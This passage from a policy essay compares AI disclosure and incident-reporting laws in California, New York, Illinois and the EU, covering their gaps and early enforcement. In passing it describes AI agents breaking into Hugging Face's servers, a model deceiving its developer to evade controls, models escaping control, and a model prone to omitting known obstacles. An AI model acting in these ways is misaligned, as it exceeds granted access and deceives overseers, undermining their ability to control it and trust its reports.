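The state receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send it summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This partly fills the gap left by system cards, which usually cover only released models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The summaries and reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised, combined information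 about incidents, starting in 2027.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

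### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's ban on false statements, the exception to that ban, and most of California's definitions. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it happened. Fines for large developers rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

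New York's law also creates an office that can write further reporting rules. Without waiting for a new law, the office could require details that developers tend to leave out, such as a test's settings and number of questions.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must publish a framework and hire an auditor every year, with both requirements starting in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law.

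Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, not whether its models are safe, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass. But the section of the law that the auditor must check includes the ban on false statements. To check this properly, an auditor would have to compare the company's public claims about catastrophic risk with its unpublished test results, which few outsiders have been able to do.

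The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, but it can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information. It sends the state the same redacted version, so officials may struggle to tell whether a redaction is justified. In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes has proposed third-party verification in a bill that went to a Senate committee in May (New York State Senate, 2026).

### The European Union's AI Act

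The EU's law covers more models than the American laws do, but more of the information stays private. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. They must also explain their models' capabilities and limits to companies that build products on them, and keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request.

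Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have further duties. They must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk.

The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, companies send the AI Office a detailed report on each model's risks. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce those risks, so a European reader may see much less than the regulator does.

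The Commission gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also test a model itself and fine a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information, but these fines don't directly cover what the company tells customers.

| Law | What the public sees | What normally goes only to authorities | Time limit for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
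|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports | Incident reports, risks from internal use | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, plus redacted audit reports from 2028 | The same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | Technical documentation, risk and incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

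### Everyday errors are mostly outside these laws

None of these laws requires a developer to publish a hallucination rate. The three states define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. If a chatbot gave thousands of people the wrong drug dose, one at a time, the harm would not meet this definition.

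A developer could therefore publish a false error rate without breaking SB 53's ban on false statements, but it could still face a case under ordinary consumer law, as Pieces Technologies did in Texas. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes large-scale harm to public health or fundamental rights. The EU's requirement that developers explain a model's limits to other companies could also cover factual errors, but it doesn't prescribe an error rate or a test.

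This narrow focus is deliberate. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes all three state laws as aimed at the most severe harms. Small factual errors, such as a wrong birthday, hardly justify emergency reports. But the new penalties therefore do little for a hospital or law firm that wants to know how often a model's answers are wrong.

### Compulsory records beside marketing

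Compulsory reports may also expose false statements that these laws don't cover, because outsiders can compare the reports with a company's advertising and its statements to investors. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn companies that a mismatch could lead to claims under AI laws as well as under securities, fraud or consumer law. The three are lawyers who advise such companies, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger. But investors filed 16 AI-related securities class actions in the United States in 2025, up from about seven in 2023.

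If a transparency report describes incident reporting for only one family of models, and the chief executive then tells investors that the company has robust reporting for every AI system built on its models, an investor could quote the report to argue that the executive's statement was misleading. Connecticut now requires large developers to give their directors quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous warnings about catastrophic risk. If a company has told investors that the risk is small, those summaries could also help to show that it knew otherwise.

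Companies take a particular legal risk when they describe their products in technical terms. In the investors' case against GM and Cruise, the judge let the investors sue over statements about "Level 4" autonomy, because an industry standard defines the term, but not over statements about "fully driverless" cars.

Two statements can also differ without either being false. Anthropic made two statements about its threshold for faster AI research, one about measured results and the other about expected results. A lawyer who compared only their conclusions could make them seem contradictory.

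### Whether liability makes reports vaguer

Pao and colleagues advise companies to check their public statements for words such as "all" and "fully", and to prefer plain, nontechnical language that nobody can measure against a legal or industry definition. They note that courts often treat general statements about safety as mere promotion. This is sound legal advice, but companies that follow it will make fewer claims that outsiders can test.

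Critics of SB 53 similarly worry that if a mistaken statement about catastrophic risk might bring a penalty, the safest course is to say as little as possible. This could cancel much of the benefit of punishing false reassurances. Suppose the penalty cut false reassurances to 40%, as in the example at the start of this section, but also made companies with good models so cautious that they gave reassurances only 60% of the time instead of 95%. A reassurance would then raise a reader's belief to 60% instead of 70%. Silence would lower it only to 40%, compared with 20% when there was no penalty.

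Defenders of the law can reply that large developers aren't free to stay silent, since they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. The good-faith exception also protects careful mistakes, and a true admission isn't a violation. These are good answers, but the law requires only "summaries", and a short, bland one might satisfy it. A company may also fear being sued over an admission under other laws, where the exception doesn't apply.

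So far, there is no obvious sign that the law has made companies say less, as some feared it would. In the law's first year, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles, and Anthropic published a system card of more than 300 pages. But nobody knows what they would have published without the law, and as far as is publicly known, the state hasn't yet punished anyone for a false statement. Companies might become more guarded after the first fine.

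### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

Shen and colleagues argue more generally that disclosure laws often fail in what they require, how the authorities enforce them, and what effect the information has. They mostly discuss rules about training data, and their main example is California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the data they used.

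A "specification gap" is a mismatch between a law's purpose and the information it requires. AB 2013 requires a developer to state whether its training data includes copyrighted material. An author who wants to know whether a particular book was used learns almost nothing from a "yes". The author would need a way to ask about that book and get a reliable answer, which no current law requires. Researchers would need the same way to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions.

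SB 53 has a similar gap. It is meant to give the public accurate information about severe risks, but a summary of results can leave out the prompts, the number of attempts and what result would have changed the company's mind. Reed and colleagues found that such details can change what a biology test seems to show.

The enforcement gap is the lack of staff and legal powers to check what companies disclose. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with American food labels. In 1994 regulators sampled foods at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A or C content. Regulators later stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Disclosures about training data are harder to check than food labels, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a model's training data by asking it questions, while a laboratory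 can measure the vitamins in cereal.

AB 2013 is especially weak because it names no enforcement agency, and the likely penalty is up to $2,500 per violation under California's general unfair competition law. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful copyright infringement. A developer that had used pirated books might therefore rationally break the disclosure law rather than reveal them, as Shen and colleagues also argue.

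SB 53 looks easier to enforce than rules on food claims. Food regulators face hundreds of thousands of claims, but probably no more than a dozen or so companies count as large frontier developers, so a small expert team could read every report. Unlike AB 2013, SB 53 names the attorney general as its enforcer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building an AI oversight programme by February 2026, according to The Criterion AI, a blog relaying a Reuters interview.

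Employees are probably the best source of information about false statements. California and Illinois protect employees who work on critical safety risks from being punished by developers for reporting serious dangers or violations to certain authorities or managers. Neither law lists outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients, so an employee dismissed for talking to METR, as two of the OpenAI researchers say they were, might not be protected.

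Finally, Shen and colleagues describe an impact gap, in which companies publish the information but nobody behaves differently. Most customers will never read a safety framework, but journalists, researchers and investors can act on it for them. Illinois makes this easier by requiring machine-readable risk summaries. A disclosure can matter even when only a few people read it, if they have the knowledge and power to respond.

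### xAI's challenge to the training data law

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that the law was too vague, would force it to reveal trade secrets, and violated the First Amendment by compelling speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Pao and colleagues, the judge reasoned that consumers could use the disclosed information to assess a model's quality and reliability. The ruling didn't settle whether the law is constitutional, and xAI was appealing it by June.

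The specification gap weakens the judge's reasoning, because consumers probably can't learn much about whether a model's answers are reliable from a list of broad data sources. They would learn far more from a measured error rate. But the lack of detail also weakens xAI's complaint, because a competitor can't copy much from a high-level summary. If California required the detail that authors and researchers want, the disclosures would be more useful, but xAI's trade secret argument would be stronger.

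If xAI wins its free speech claim, that could encourage challenges to other disclosure laws. SB 53 might be easier to defend than AB 2013, since preventing mass deaths is a stronger reason to compel a report than helping people choose a chatbot. SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets.

### Enforcement so far

The best-known allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex a high cybersecurity risk but released it without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI argued that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

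According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said SB 53 required developers to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

Outsiders could make a specific allegation within days of the release because OpenAI had published its framework and its risk rating. But when companies write the rules that bind them, an ambiguous sentence can make a violation hard to prove. The outcome of the dispute could matter outside California, because New York and Illinois copied much of the California law's wording. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that how California applies SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere.

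After the attack on Hugging Face, 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If California's SB 53 had clearly covered the incident, that state at least would have had a right to a report within 15 days. OpenAI has since proposed changes to the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) raises the possibility that the changes would give OpenAI an advantage over competitors, but also quotes the view that more advanced models may need such protections.
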